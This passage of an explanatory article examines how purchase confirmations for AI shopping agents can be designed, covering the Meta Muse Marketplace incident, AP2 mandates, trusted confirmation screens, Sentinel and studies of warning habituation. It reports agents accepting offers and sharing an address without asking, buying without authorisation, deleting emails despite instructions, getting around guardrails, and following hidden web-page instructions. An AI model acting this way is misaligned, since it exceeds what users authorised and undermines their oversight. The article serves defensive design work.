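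Even a good rule needs enforcement, because models don't always follow it. The ZOZO researchers turned each participant's answers into a short written policy and added it to the models' instructions. The rate of unauthorised purchases fell by 35 percentage points on average, but one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, still bought in 48% of the cases where it should have asked or refused.

### When does an agent commit its user?

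All these signs depend on the agent knowing which of its acts need checking. A sale that Meta's Muse arranged in September 2026 shows how an agent can commit its user without making a payment. The evidence comes from one user, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, and from screenshots he posted.

Robb listed a keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse deal with buyers. Muse accepted a low offer, gave a buyer Robb's address and arranged an evening pickup, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm, received the automatic reply "Yep I'm here!" and left at 9:38. Robb learned about the visit only afterwards.

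No money left Robb's account, so a payment prompt couldn't have stopped the deal, and the price was below most confirmation thresholds. Mint reports that, according to Meta, Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending messages. Smartmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* explains that Muse had already asked Robb whether it could send Marketplace messages once or permanently, and he chose "Allow Always". The message template contained the pickup address he had entered.

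Robb had still expected Muse to ask before it accepted a particular offer. Meta's review found no breach of its privacy rules, according to Smartmania, and Robb says the company promised to explain the permission more clearly. The Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times that Meta also acknowledged an error with another item, when Muse suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum.

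The permission covered a messaging channel, but messages sent through it can have very different consequences. Telling a buyer that a keyboard is still available commits nobody to anything, while accepting a price leads the buyer to expect a sale, and agreeing on a time makes them travel. The user can't take back an address once the buyer has read it. A reasonable test is whether another person will rely on the message, or whether the user would lose something by withdrawing it. By that test, Muse should have asked before accepting the offer, and one prompt could have covered the price, address and time.

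Shopping agents can make similar commitments before they pay. An agent might tell a second-hand seller "I'll take it", bid in an auction or start a free trial that later charges the card. Adding an item to a cart usually commits the user to nothing, because they can remove it. How cautious an agent looks can depend heavily on which actions count as commitments. *Preference Is Not Permission* counted adding to the cart, and one model, Llama-4-Maverick, committed in 77% of cases with weak evidence. Counting only checkout and purchase would have cut that to 10%.

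After the visit, Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and it replied that it would. But an agent may not keep following an instruction given in a chat. Yan cites a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox after she had told it to confirm before acting. Separate software could hold back any message that contains an address or accepts an offer, but an acceptance is harder to recognise than a payment. For example, "Fine, see you at eight" can accept an offer without mentioning a price or using the word "accept".

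## Does the order placed match the cart that was approved?

A user can read a confirmation prompt carefully and still receive the wrong item, because the user's wishes, the agent's cart, the summary on the screen and the order that reaches the shop can all differ. In this example, a user wants road shoes in size 41 and approves a total of 94.95 euros.

| Mismatch between | Example | Can careful reading catch it? |
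|---|---|---|
| The user's wishes and the cart | The agent picks a trail shoe in size 40 | Yes, if the screen gives the model and size |
| The cart and the summary | The cart contains size 40, but the screen says size 41 | No |
| The approval and the order | The shop later raises the delivery charge, switches to size 42 or adds a subscription | No |

A higher catch rate helps only when the cart is wrong and the summary describes it accurately. Software has to check that the summary matches the cart and that the final order matches the approved cart.

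### Wishes that software can't check

A program can check a cart against "size 41" or "at most 100 euros", but not against "comfortable". American Express plans to protect cardholders whose AI agents make mistakes, but ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that claims may be unavailable when the customer's intent is "subjective or non-verifiable", as with "best" or "really nice". Cardholders must also try to return the item first, where possible.

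If someone asks for "the best running shoes under 100 euros", a charge of 120 euros clearly breaks the instruction, but trail shoes at 94.95 euros might not, even if the user hates them. Clarifying questions about size and surface reduce this problem because the answers give both the user and the software specific requirements to check.

### A summary is not the cart

The shop holds the full order data, and the agent's app summarizes it in a few lines on a screen. If a language model writes those lines, it can leave out a shoe size or the words "final sale". Lee Campbell, who leads identity and authentication for Android at Google, said merchants struggle to ensure that an agent "accurately represents what you offer and the conditions attached to it", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*.

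Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the shop signs the checkout data, and the platform must verify that signature before showing the checkout to the user. A valid signature confirms that the items and prices came from the shop unaltered, but the platform still has to display them correctly.

In one example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user is asked to approve the purchase of a pet rabbit for $150. The request contains the table the user reads and, separately, the order data the user approves. Fixed code should generate the table from the order data so that the two always agree. The table has columns for name, quantity, price and total, so a shoe buyer would see the size only if the shop had put it in the product name.

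### A total that can still change

A cart total is often provisional. In its developer guide, Shopify describes cart totals as estimates and advises creating a checkout when the buyer is ready to buy. In *Native checkout REST API implementation*, Google opens the checkout by sending the shop only the buyer's city, state and ZIP code. The payment company Adyen checks stock and calculates tax and delivery with the merchant when the platform opens a checkout.

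A prompt based on an early total may leave out part of the cost, so the agent should ask for approval only after the shop has the full address and has calculated the final amount.

A final total can also expire. A checkout under UCP lasts six hours unless the shop sets another time, so a user who answers a morning prompt in the evening may be approving an expired offer. Discounts can also be removed, because a shop may apply a store-card discount before it has verified the card. A user who approved 86.05 euros with 10% off the shoes would owe 94.95 euros if they then paid with a different card.

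### How AP2 ties the approval to the order

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) makes such changes detectable. Version 0.2 dates from April 2026, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026). Google has contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, where work on the core specification continues.

When the user is present, the shoe purchase goes through these steps:

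1. The agent and the shop assemble the cart. The shop creates a checkout that lists the shoes, the delivery and the total of 94.95 euros, and signs it.
2. The agent asks the wallet which payment methods are available and selects one.
3. The agent drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and the Payment Mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card.
4. The trusted surface shows the user the contents of both mandates. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
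5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which verifies it and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which compares the approved checkout with the current one.
7. The shop's payment processor verifies that the token belongs to this checkout, then processes the payment.
8. The processor and the shop return signed receipts that refer to the mandates.

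Both mandates contain the same hash of the shop's signed checkout. A hash is a short code computed from data, and changing even one digit of the total would produce a different code. A Payment Mandate for the shoes therefore can't be used to pay for another checkout.

At step 6, UCP also requires the shop to confirm that the approved checkout and the current one have the same identifier, totals and items. If the delivery charge rose by 5 euros after the user's approval, the totals would differ and the shop couldn't complete the order on the old approval.

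Either the user's wallet or the agent's provider can sign at step 4. If the user holds a digital credential from a bank or card network, their wallet can sign with the key tied to it. Otherwise, the provider can sign with its own key once the user has consented, so the shop has to trust the provider to sign only after consent.

Articles about the earlier version use different names. In AP2's *Core Concepts*, a user who was present signed a Cart Mandate for a finished cart, and a user who would be absent signed an Intent Mandate. Version 0.2 replaces these with a "closed" Checkout Mandate for a finished cart and an "open" one for a set of conditions. The Payment Mandate kept its name but now also has open and closed forms.

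The mandates' contents also changed. An Intent Mandate included the agent's plain-language description of what the user wanted, and AP2's *Life of a Transaction* left the merchant to decide whether it could meet the request. Open mandates instead contain conditions that code can check, such as a list of permitted products. The software must treat any condition it doesn't recognise as unmet.

### The record when the user is away

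A user who will be absent signs open mandates in advance. These name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them. When the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs the closed mandates itself. The shop checks the cart against the permitted items and merchants, and the wallet checks the payment against the permitted payees and amounts.

| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
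| What the user approved | The finished checkout | Conditions, such as products, shops and a price range |
| Who signed the final order | The user, or the agent provider after the user's consent | The agent |
| Mandates in the record | Two closed | Two open and two closed |
| What the record can show in a dispute | The user approved this order | The order met the conditions the user approved |

In AP2's worked example, a user gives an agent one hour to buy one pair of gold trainers from one merchant for at most $200. The agent signs an order for $199 after 19 seconds. AP2 recommends that permissions last only as long as the agent needs to finish the task, but an agent waiting for a price drop could need weeks, and by then the user may have bought shoes elsewhere.

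In the example's open mandate, the product's title is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", and only the product code indicates a women's size 9. A user who sees only the title would approve the shoe without seeing its size.

A request for "running shoes for at most 100 euros" is harder to turn into conditions. AP2's standard condition for items is a list of product codes, so the agent has to search, then propose a list. If the agent puts the trail shoe in size 40 on the list and the user approves it, the later order will pass the check.

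AP2 also tries to prevent duplicate orders. If one shop is slow to respond, the agent may not use the same permission at another until the first has sent a signed rejection.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that nobody altered the approved data and identifies the key that signed them. It doesn't show that the data reflect what the user wanted, so a mistaken approval of the trail shoes would pass every check.

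Aviv and colleagues conclude that a purchase with valid signatures may still not reflect the user's intent if someone has manipulated the information behind it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

AP2's designers accept that they can't prevent every manipulation of an agent, and they rely on limits to contain the damage. Like a spending cap on a card, these limits can still allow an order for the wrong shoes if the price is low enough.

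Louck and colleagues built A-VIP, a defence that compares each line of the cart with the listing shown and flags spending that the user's signed instruction didn't authorise. They report that it blocked two of the three types of manipulation they studied, with no false positives. In the third type, the cart matches the listing, so A-VIP can only show the unauthorised spending to the user and ask for confirmation. This adds some prompts, although they also report that stating a budget eliminates the extra ones. The team was testing its own defence, and has released the code and 1,544 test scenarios.

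A-VIP probably wouldn't catch the trail shoes, because they match the shop's listing and cost less than 100 euros. The user would still have to notice the mistake.

### Tokens for one amount and one shop

A payment token can enforce some limits even if the shop or the agent makes a mistake. Which mistakes it catches depends on what the issuer ties it to. In the table, the user has approved 94.95 euros for size 41, and every party applies its limits correctly.

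| What happens next | Saved card details | Token for exactly €94.95 at this shop | Token for up to €100 at this shop | Token tied to the signed checkout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total rises to €99.95 | Paid | Refused | Paid | Refused |
| The agent pays another shop | Paid | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| The shop switches to size 42 before payment, at the same price | Paid | Paid | Paid | Refused |
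| The shop charges correctly but packs size 42 | Paid | Paid | Paid | Paid |

AP2 uses the token in the last column. The Payment Mandate contains the payee, amount, card and a hash of the checkout, but not the product names. The payment processor can therefore detect a different cart without learning what the user bought.

American Express proposes something closer to the token for up to 100 euros. According to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, the customer approves instructions such as the merchant and maximum budget before the agent buys. The system then creates a token representing those instructions, which the agent can use to obtain a payment credential with the same limits. The card issuer receives the approved instructions before the purchase instead of after a dispute. ABC Money reports that the framework, published on 13 October 2026, had no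 live integrations.

A payment token for an exact amount suits a pair of shoes with a fixed price, but it would fail for a bag of apples that turns out 40 grams heavier than expected. A token with a slightly higher limit avoids this, but the shop could then also charge more for the shoes.

### Which changes need a new approval?

UCP's exact comparison is simple, but it requires a new approval for any change in the total, even a price cut. An agent provider could instead let the user approve a small tolerance. AP2 supports this through a permitted range for the final amount, with a minimum, a maximum and a currency.

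The earlier cost model can suggest how large the tolerance should be. Let r be the chance that a user who noticed the higher price would refuse it, d the catch rate and c the cost of a prompt. If refusing lets the user buy at the old price elsewhere, the break-even price rise is

rise = c / (r × d)

With a prompt cost of 0.20 euros, a 60% catch rate and a 10% chance of refusal, the agent should ask again if the price has risen by more than about 3.30 euros. It could pay 97.95 euros for the shoes without asking again but should ask at 99.95. It should always ask above 100 euros, because the user set that limit.

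A percentage tolerance is a poor substitute for a fixed amount because answering a prompt takes the same effort whatever the price. A 5% tolerance would let the 95-euro shoes rise by 4.75 euros and a 900-euro laptop by 45. But people probably care less about a 3-euro rise on a laptop than on shoes, so the tolerance could grow somewhat with price.

Shops that learn the tolerance have a reason to charge up to it. AP2 puts the price range in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the wallet, the card network and the payment processor. A large retailer that processes its own payments could presumably see it.

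AP2 also lets the user permit substitutions by approving a list of acceptable products for each line of the order. In the documentation's example, the order must contain either a red or a blue style of shoe, plus one named pair of socks. An order with both shoes or no socks fails the check.

This rule would be awkward for groceries. If each of 20 items had a 2% chance of being out of stock, about a third of baskets would lack at least one item and fail the check. Allowing one alternative for each item would cut that to under 1% if shortages were independent, but a shop that has run out of one oat milk may have run out of the others too.

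A grocer may discover the shortage only while packing, after the software has checked the mandate. The shop may also not know which substitutes are acceptable, because AP2 protects privacy by requiring the agent to reveal only the parts of an open mandate needed to verify the current order. If the cart contains one brand of muesli, the shop learns that this brand is acceptable, but not which others are. The agent would have to send the substitution rules separately.

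Substitution rules should reflect how much harm a bad swap could do. A different brand of washing-up liquid rarely matters, but a different muesli could be dangerous for someone with a nut allergy. If the user doesn't respond to a proposed swap in time, leaving the item out and refunding it is usually safer than guessing.

| Change after approval | Continue without asking | Ask again |
|---|---|---|
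| Total, including tax and delivery | It falls, or rises within the tolerance | It rises further or exceeds the user's limit |
| Delivery date | The order still arrives by the date the user needs it | It arrives later |
| Substitution | The user has already accepted the alternative | The user hasn't, or the size or allergens differ |
| Seller | The user has approved the new seller for this purchase | The seller is new |
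| Delivery address | Never | Always |
| Recurring charge | Never, unless the user has approved its terms | Always otherwise |

A price tolerance, like a price threshold, can miss an added subscription, so the agent has to check for recurring terms. AP2 has a separate condition for an agent's repeated payments, which can set their frequency, their maximum number, and a total budget.

A budget of this kind, such as 300 euros a month, also needs someone to keep the running total. Each shop has records of only its own orders, and each wallet has records of only the payments it handles. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, released a draft framework for a shared service where companies could register and look up what a consumer has authorised. The draft covers recurring purchases and cumulative budgets, and comments were due by 30 September 2026. With such a service,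 a wallet could check how much of the 300 euros was left before it issued another token.

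## Who should control the confirmation screen?

The signatures in AP2 protect an order once the user has approved it, but the user relies on a screen to know what the order contains. If the agent writes that screen, it will repeat its own mistakes in the check meant to catch them. Suppose the user wants road shoes in size 41, and the agent misreads a shop's page and picks trail shoes in size 40. Its summary will describe road shoes in size 41, and the user will approve the order even after reading every word.

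The agent can also misread the reply. In a chat, a model has to decide whether "the blue ones look good" is approval to buy. The model that reviews Claude Code's actions sometimes made this kind of mistake in Anthropic's tests. An agent that follows hidden instructions on a web page might report an approval the user never gave.

### What a trusted surface has to do

A trusted surface keeps both the question and the answer out of the agent's hands. It has to meet three conditions:

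1. The details on the screen come from the shop or the wallet, not from the agent.
2. The agent can't alter the display. Otherwise it could hide a delivery charge.
3. The agent can't supply the answer. A program that controls the whole computer can click any button a person can, so the screen has to ask for something the agent lacks, such as a fingerprint.

The last condition rules out some familiar methods. A one-time passcode sent by email works only if nobody else reads the inbox, and Muse users can let the agent read their mail.

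"Agent" here means the model and the software it controls, not the company behind it. OpenAI makes both the agent and ChatGPT Wallet, but it can still meet all three conditions if ordinary code draws the approval screen from the shop's data and the model can't change the screen. The user then has to trust that OpenAI built it that way. Face ID doesn't remove the need for this trust, because it normally confirms only that the right person is there, whatever the app has displayed.

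| Design | What the user sees | What the signature covers | What the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | Whatever the agent writes | Nothing | The agent |
| Wallet's payment sheet | Shop, total and card, plus any items the shop lists | Usually the payment data | The wallet and the operating system |
| Bank app | Amount and payee | Amount and payee | The bank's app and the phone |
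| Secure Payment Confirmation | Payee, total and card | The same details | The browser and the device |
| Android Protected Confirmation | One short statement | The statement, plus data the user doesn't see | The phone's secure hardware and its firmware |
| Hardware wallet | Recipient and amount, if the device can decode them | The whole transaction | The device and its maker |

A payment sheet is the panel that a wallet such as Apple Pay or Google Pay opens over a shop's page or app. The wallet draws the panel, so an agent working inside the page can't change it, but the shop supplies the lines of text. Many shops send only a subtotal, delivery and tax, so details such as a shoe size don't appear.

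A bank's app is usually harder for the agent to reach, but it can't show the item's size either, because the bank normally doesn't receive that detail. If the user lets an agent operate the phone that runs the bank's app, the app is no longer separate from the agent.

### The code covers the price, not the shoes

For online payments that need strong customer authentication, the European Commission's 2018 regulation requires dynamic linking. The bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must work only for that amount and payee. The bank must also protect the displayed details from tampering.

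One common way to do this is for the payer's device to compute

code = Sign(k; payee, amount, challenge)

where k is a secret key that stays on the device and the challenge is a random number that the bank uses only once, so that nobody can reuse an old code. The bank then checks the code against the payment request it received.

For the shoes, the code would cover the shop's name and the price of 94.95 euros. The bank would reject a charge of 99.95, but the code would still match if the cart held trail shoes instead of road shoes, or a jacket at the same price. The code also doesn't cover the delivery address or the return terms. Dynamic linking protects against thieves who redirect or inflate a payment, which they can do without changing the items.

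Signing the items as well would only partly fix this. AP2's Payment Mandate already includes a hash of the checkout, but users can't tell from a hash which shoe size they are buying. They confirm the size only if the screen shows it, using the same data that was hashed.

When a bank uses one of the exemptions for small or low-risk payments, there may be no code at all.

### Secure Payment Confirmation in the browser

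Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, lets a browser show and sign the payment details. W3C (2023) promoted it as a way to make Europe's authentication rules less burdensome at checkout. SPC builds on passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret key that the user unlocks with a fingerprint or a similar check. An ordinary passkey verifies the user but provides no standard evidence of what they saw on screen.

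Under W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a payment goes through these steps:

1. The user registers a passkey with the bank once and can then use it at different shops.
2. At checkout, the bank sends the shop a random challenge and the identifiers of the user's passkeys.
3. The shop passes these to the browser, with its own name or web address, the total and a description of the card.
4. The browser shows the payee, total and card in a window that a malicious website can't bypass. If the user agrees and passes the fingerprint check, the device signs those details.
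5. The shop forwards the signature to the bank, which compares the signed details with the ones it expected and decides whether to authorise the payment.

The signed data has no field for the items, so SPC has the same gap as dynamic linking.

The user also has to trust the browser, which is awkward when the agent is built into it, as with Google's agent in Chrome. The specification includes a mode for automated testing in which the browser acts "as if the user has seen the transaction details and accepted them". A browser should first check that it is being automated, but an agent that controls a browser may use the same automation tools. In this mode the passkey should still require a fingerprint, but its signature would indicate that the browser had displayed the transaction details when it had not.

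SPC works only with a passkey on the same device as the browser. Muse browses from a computer in Meta's cloud, which has no fingerprint sensor, so a shop that requested SPC there would probably have to use another check.

Browser support is also incomplete. Web Platform DX's *Secure payment confirmation* lists Chrome and Edge from version 139, released in August 2025, but not Firefox or Safari. This could delay the standard, because W3C requires two independent implementations before SPC can advance, and Edge is built on the same code as Chrome. A Chrome developer told Jacobs (2026) of W3C by email that keys tied to a single device were now available on macOS and Windows. Banks may need these keys because a passkey that syncs between devices may not satisfy regulators who want proof that the payer holds a particular device.

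### Screens protected by hardware

A browser can't be more secure than the operating system beneath it. Android Protected Confirmation, available on some phones since Android 9, asks for approval on a screen that the operating system doesn't control. Android's *Protected Confirmation* describes the approval as highly reliable even if an attacker has taken over the operating system's core. Android's *Protected confirmation implementation* requires the phone to block any input to the dialog that the user didn't make while it was open.

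An app gives the phone a short statement to display. In the example in Android's developer guide, Ashlyn sees a prompt to confirm that she wants to send $500 to Jordan. If she agrees, a key in the phone signs the statement and any extra data the app has attached. According to the guide, she has confirmed only the statement, and the bank or shop must never assume that the extra data matches it.

If the statement reads "Pay 94.95 euros to the shoe shop?" and the extra data contains the full order, the signature covers the shoe size even though the buyer never saw it. The app also writes the statement, so an agent that controls the app could make the secure screen display a false one. The hardware proves only that the user saw the statement, so the bank or shop still has to compare it with the real order.

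Few developers adopted the feature. Android's engineers marked it as deprecated, partly because each phone maker had to maintain its own screen code in the secure hardware. They noted that apps could instead use keys that unlock after a fingerprint, which are less secure but more widespread. OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* records a later reversal, which called the change an "inadvertent partial deprecation". The developer guide still describes the feature, but its future is unclear. Android's *ConfirmationPrompt* says the necessary hardware "may not always be available", so a shopping agent that works on many phones can't depend on it.

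Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to a person's cryptocurrency, have their own screen and buttons, so malware on the computer can request a payment but can't approve it. The user still has to understand the display. Recipients often appear as long strings of characters, and some devices can show only a hash for a complicated transaction, so users approve it without seeing its details. These devices also sign payments rather than shopping carts, and most shoppers don't own one.

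### Meta's Sentinel

Meta puts its main safeguard between the agent and the internet. For each user, Meta runs Muse on a dedicated virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. According to Meta (2026), a separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine but is separated from Muse at the system level. Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and asks the user for permission when needed. Muse can use stored passwords and payment methods without seeing them.

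Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Meta executives acknowledged that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex, so Muse does some previously authorised, lower-risk tasks without asking.

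Even an order at a shop that already has the user's card on file has to pass through Sentinel, so the system can require approval for every purchase without relying on Muse to follow the rule.

However, controlling what leaves the machine doesn't make the approval screen accurate. An order sent to a shop may contain only a product code, so Sentinel would need data from the shop to tell the user that the code means a trail shoe in size 40. Meta doesn't explain in its announcement who writes the text of the request. Meta calls Sentinel an agent, so it may also rely on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. Sentinel can't fix a permission that is too broad, either, such as Matt Robb's "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages.

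The evidence that Muse stays within its limits is mixed. SiliconANGLE quotes a Meta engineer saying that the agent can't override Sentinel. But AI Central's *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant* cites a Reuters report that employees testing Muse described it getting around guardrails and exposing personal iCloud photos.

Users also have to trust Meta. One of its executives told Wired that the company could technically look inside users' virtual machines. Meta planned to offer a version by the end of 2026 that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds. This would protect the user's data, but Meta would still write the software that displays the approval.

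### Proof that travels between companies

A shop or bank that receives an approval can't see the screen that produced it. The FIDO Alliance is working on shared evidence for agent payments. Its chief technology officer, Kaushik, describes two contributions to this work, AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. It ties the user to a cryptographic key, records the limits on what the agent may do, and lets the shop and the card issuer each see only the parts they need.

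Verifiable Intent doesn't depend on AP2, so other payment systems could use it. Like AP2's signatures, its records can't show that the screen displayed the data correctly or that the user read it. Kaushik mentions reusing FIDO's certification work for agent payments. A certificate for confirmation screens would be useful if an independent laboratory had tested whether an agent could alter the screens.

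### What a separate screen costs

Small screens suit short orders. A device with room for four items would need five pages for a basket of 20 grocery items, and few people would read the last page. Android's protected screen takes only a short statement, so the designer has to decide which details to leave out.

A separate screen also works only if the user is there to respond. An SPC request expires after at most an hour, and W3C's sample code allows six minutes. A UCP checkout lasts six hours by default, so a user in meetings all afternoon could miss several requests for the same pair of shoes. Pre-approval avoids this, but the user then sees only the conditions, not the finished cart.

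The most common problem may be too many prompts. For a single order, a buyer could answer the agent in chat, approve the cart in the agent's app, use a fingerprint in the wallet and confirm the amount in the bank app. At 156 orders a year, that is 624 responses. The chat message comes first and may be the only prompt that mentions the item's size, so the buyer may decide there and treat the rest as formalities. Akhawe and Felt suspected that people did this with browser warnings that took several clicks. The agent could skip its own question and open the wallet's payment sheet, with the shop's item list included.

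Whoever owns the confirmation sheet can decide which agents may open it, which card appears first and what access costs. Apple kept the iPhone's tap-to-pay chip for its own wallet until 2024, when it settled an EU competition case by opening the chip to rivals. Shops also want to control the payment step and lose fewer buyers. Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC) is a compromise in which the shop starts the request, the browser draws the window and the bank verifies the result.

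An agent provider is a poor choice if it earns a fee only when the user approves. The wallet seems better, provided the user can choose it and it receives the shop's item list. Stripe has a further reason to show mistakes clearly in its Link wallet, because it covers some returns. A bank has a similar interest in preventing disputes but usually doesn't have the item list.

Even an accurate screen can go unread. Let a be the chance that the screen shows a mistake correctly and d the catch rate for mistakes that are shown. Then

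share of wrong orders stopped = a × d

If an agent's own summary reveals 70% of its mistakes (an assumed figure) and users catch 13.6% of those (the rate among Anthropic's testers), the prompt stops about 9.5% of wrong orders. A perfectly accurate screen would raise this to 13.6%. Keeping the agent's summary but doubling users' catch rate through closer attention would raise it to about 19%. For ordinary mistakes, attention may therefore matter more than who controls the screen. But an attacker who manipulates the agent and controls its summary can hide almost all of its mistakes, so even careful readers would catch almost none.

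## How can a confirmation be designed so that people check it?

A confirmation screen can make people look at an important detail by disabling the approve button until they do something with that detail. In experiments, more people noticed a change with this design than with an ordinary window. After 20 or more repetitions, at least twice as many noticed it, though most of these experiments lasted only minutes. An agent can also ask less often, which leaves people more attention for the orders that matter.

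### Making people touch the detail

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) asked 872 people online to click "yes" on the same pop-up window as often as they could. One line of the window counted the clicks. Usually after two and a half minutes, that line changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish the task early.

With an ordinary window, 14% of people followed the instruction the first time it appeared. Highlighting the instruction in yellow and black raised this only to 15%. When people had to move the mouse across the instruction before they could choose "yes", 58% followed it. When they had to retype it, 73% did.

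The yellow highlight had seemed more effective in an earlier experiment by the same team, in which each person saw the window only once. The window asked people to install software, and for some of them it gave the publisher's name as "Miicr0s0ft". With a plain window, 61% installed the software despite the misspelling, compared with 39% when the name was highlighted. The highlight may have worked at first only because it was new, though the two experiments also used different tasks.

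Reading the detail didn't always change people's decisions. Of the 96 people who had to retype the misspelled name, 31 still installed the software, and 23 of them could later pick the name out of a list. In pilot tests, people who installed it anyway often said their antivirus software made them feel safe. Similarly, a shopper might retype "trail shoe" without realising it's the wrong shoe for pavements.

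In a follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied how often people saw the window before it changed. Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated that experiment in *Replication* (2019) with the plain window and the one that required a swipe of the mouse. The table gives the share of people who noticed the change at once.

| Times seen before the change | Original, plain | Original, swipe | Repeat, plain | Repeat, swipe |
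|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

In the original study, swiping kept working however often people had seen the window. In the repeat study, its success rate fell by a third, so swiping probably slows habituation without preventing it. After 20 windows, it was still more than twice as effective as the plain window.

In the repeat, the first swipe took a median of 32 seconds. By the twentieth window, swiping took under 5 seconds, compared with 2 for the plain window. For someone who makes 156 purchases a year, an extra 3 seconds each time would add up to about 8 minutes.

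Sellers may worry more about losing good orders. In another experiment by Bravo-Lillo's team, people playing an online game saw a request for a harmless permission. With a plain window, 47 of 82 people granted it, but only 7 of 30 did when they had to retype the request. Retyping barely reduced installations of genuine software in the earlier experiment, so it is unclear how many good orders it would lose.

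People who clicked carelessly in these experiments lost nothing, so Busse and colleagues ran a larger study with 1,236 people and money at stake. Some participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each properly signed message they opened, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they opened one signed "Unknown". They chose wrongly 12 to 14 percentage points less often than people without a bonus. Swiping clearly helped only people who had already seen 20 windows, and cut their rate of wrong choices by about 18 points.

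People who lost more money at their first mistake also made slightly better choices afterwards. The link was weak, but it fits the idea that receiving the wrong item makes a shopper more careful for a while.

### Changing how the screen looks

Changing a warning's appearance is the only one of these remedies that researchers have tested over several weeks. In the three-week app store experiment, students whose permission lists kept changing in appearance went on refusing more of the risky apps than students who saw the same layout throughout. Vance and colleagues used 16 designs, half of them animated, and gave each student a new set of four every four days. Each list a student saw lowered the log-odds of refusing a risky app by about 0.012 with the changing designs, compared with 0.027 with the unchanging layout.

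Changing the look of a wallet's payment screen every few days could make fraud easier, because users recognise a genuine screen partly by its appearance and a fake could pass for the latest version. A safer option might be to keep the screen's look constant and change which detail the user has to touch, such as the size on one order and the delivery address on the next. Nobody seems to have tested this on purchases.

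### Answering before seeing the agent's choice

People can also commit to an answer before they see what the AI recommends. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements and makes people think. Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), found that cognitive forcing reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations of the advice did. It most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so it may do less for the shoppers who most need help.

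There was also a trade-off between how well people performed and how much they liked and trusted the system. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies these exercises to an AI's plan for a writing task, warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce trust. A shopper who finds the exercise annoying can switch to another agent or turn on pre-approval.

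Some login apps use a lighter version of the same idea. They ask the user to type a number shown on the device that is signing in, so users can't approve a login by reflex, and a user who didn't start the login doesn't know what to type.

A shopping agent could use this for shoe sizes. The confirmation could offer the buttons 40, 41 and 42 without revealing which size is in the cart. If the user taps 41 and the cart contains 40, the software stops the order. The user only has to know their own size, not notice the mistake. This wouldn't catch the wrong type of shoe unless the screen also asked about that, and each extra question makes the agent less useful.

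### One approval for several orders

The simplest way to ask less often is to combine orders. The invented month from the discussion of price thresholds has 13 orders in five weeks, so an agent that asked once a week about all that week's orders would send 5 prompts. Under that model's assumptions, the catch rate would be 44% instead of 12%, and the user would save €4.98 after interruption costs. Asking only about the laptop would save slightly more, €5.20, but the weekly prompts cover every order.

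This assumes that people check a list of three orders as reliably as a single order and that the list takes no more time. If they caught a third fewer mistakes in the lists than in the single laptop order, the gain would fall to €4.31. The user would also have to wait up to a week for batteries.

A daily digest would do little for this shopper, because someone who buys three things a week would usually find one item in it or none. A digest makes more sense for an agent that also sends messages and books appointments. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then presenting all the changes together, so that the user can judge related actions side by side. A shopping agent could show a tent, a sleeping bag and a stove as one camping trip, where a summer sleeping bag chosen for a winter trip would stand out. Claude Code's users rejected whole plans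 far more often than single actions, which is consistent with people judging larger units more actively.

Pre-approval with a cap removes the prompts within its limits, but those limits tend to grow. Wang and colleagues found that "always allow" buttons and session-wide permissions in current agents keep widening what an agent may do, with no systematic way of narrowing it again. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises companies to tie each standing permission to a specific operation, make it easy to revoke, and ask for it again at set intervals when the risk is higher. By that standard, a shopper could pre-approve "coffee from this shop, up to 20 euros, until June" but not "groceries". AWS cites no experiment to support this advice.

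### A jumper and a flight

A user can also correct a mistake after the purchase. Suppose an agent gets 2 orders in 100 wrong and each prompt costs 20 cents of the user's time, valued at 20 euros an hour as before.

If an agent orders a refundable jumper in the wrong size, the user will almost certainly notice when trying it on. Returning it takes half an hour, or 10 euros' worth of time. With a 2% chance of a mistake, the average cost is 0.02 × 10 euros, or 20 cents per jumper. A prompt would break even only if the user caught every mistake.

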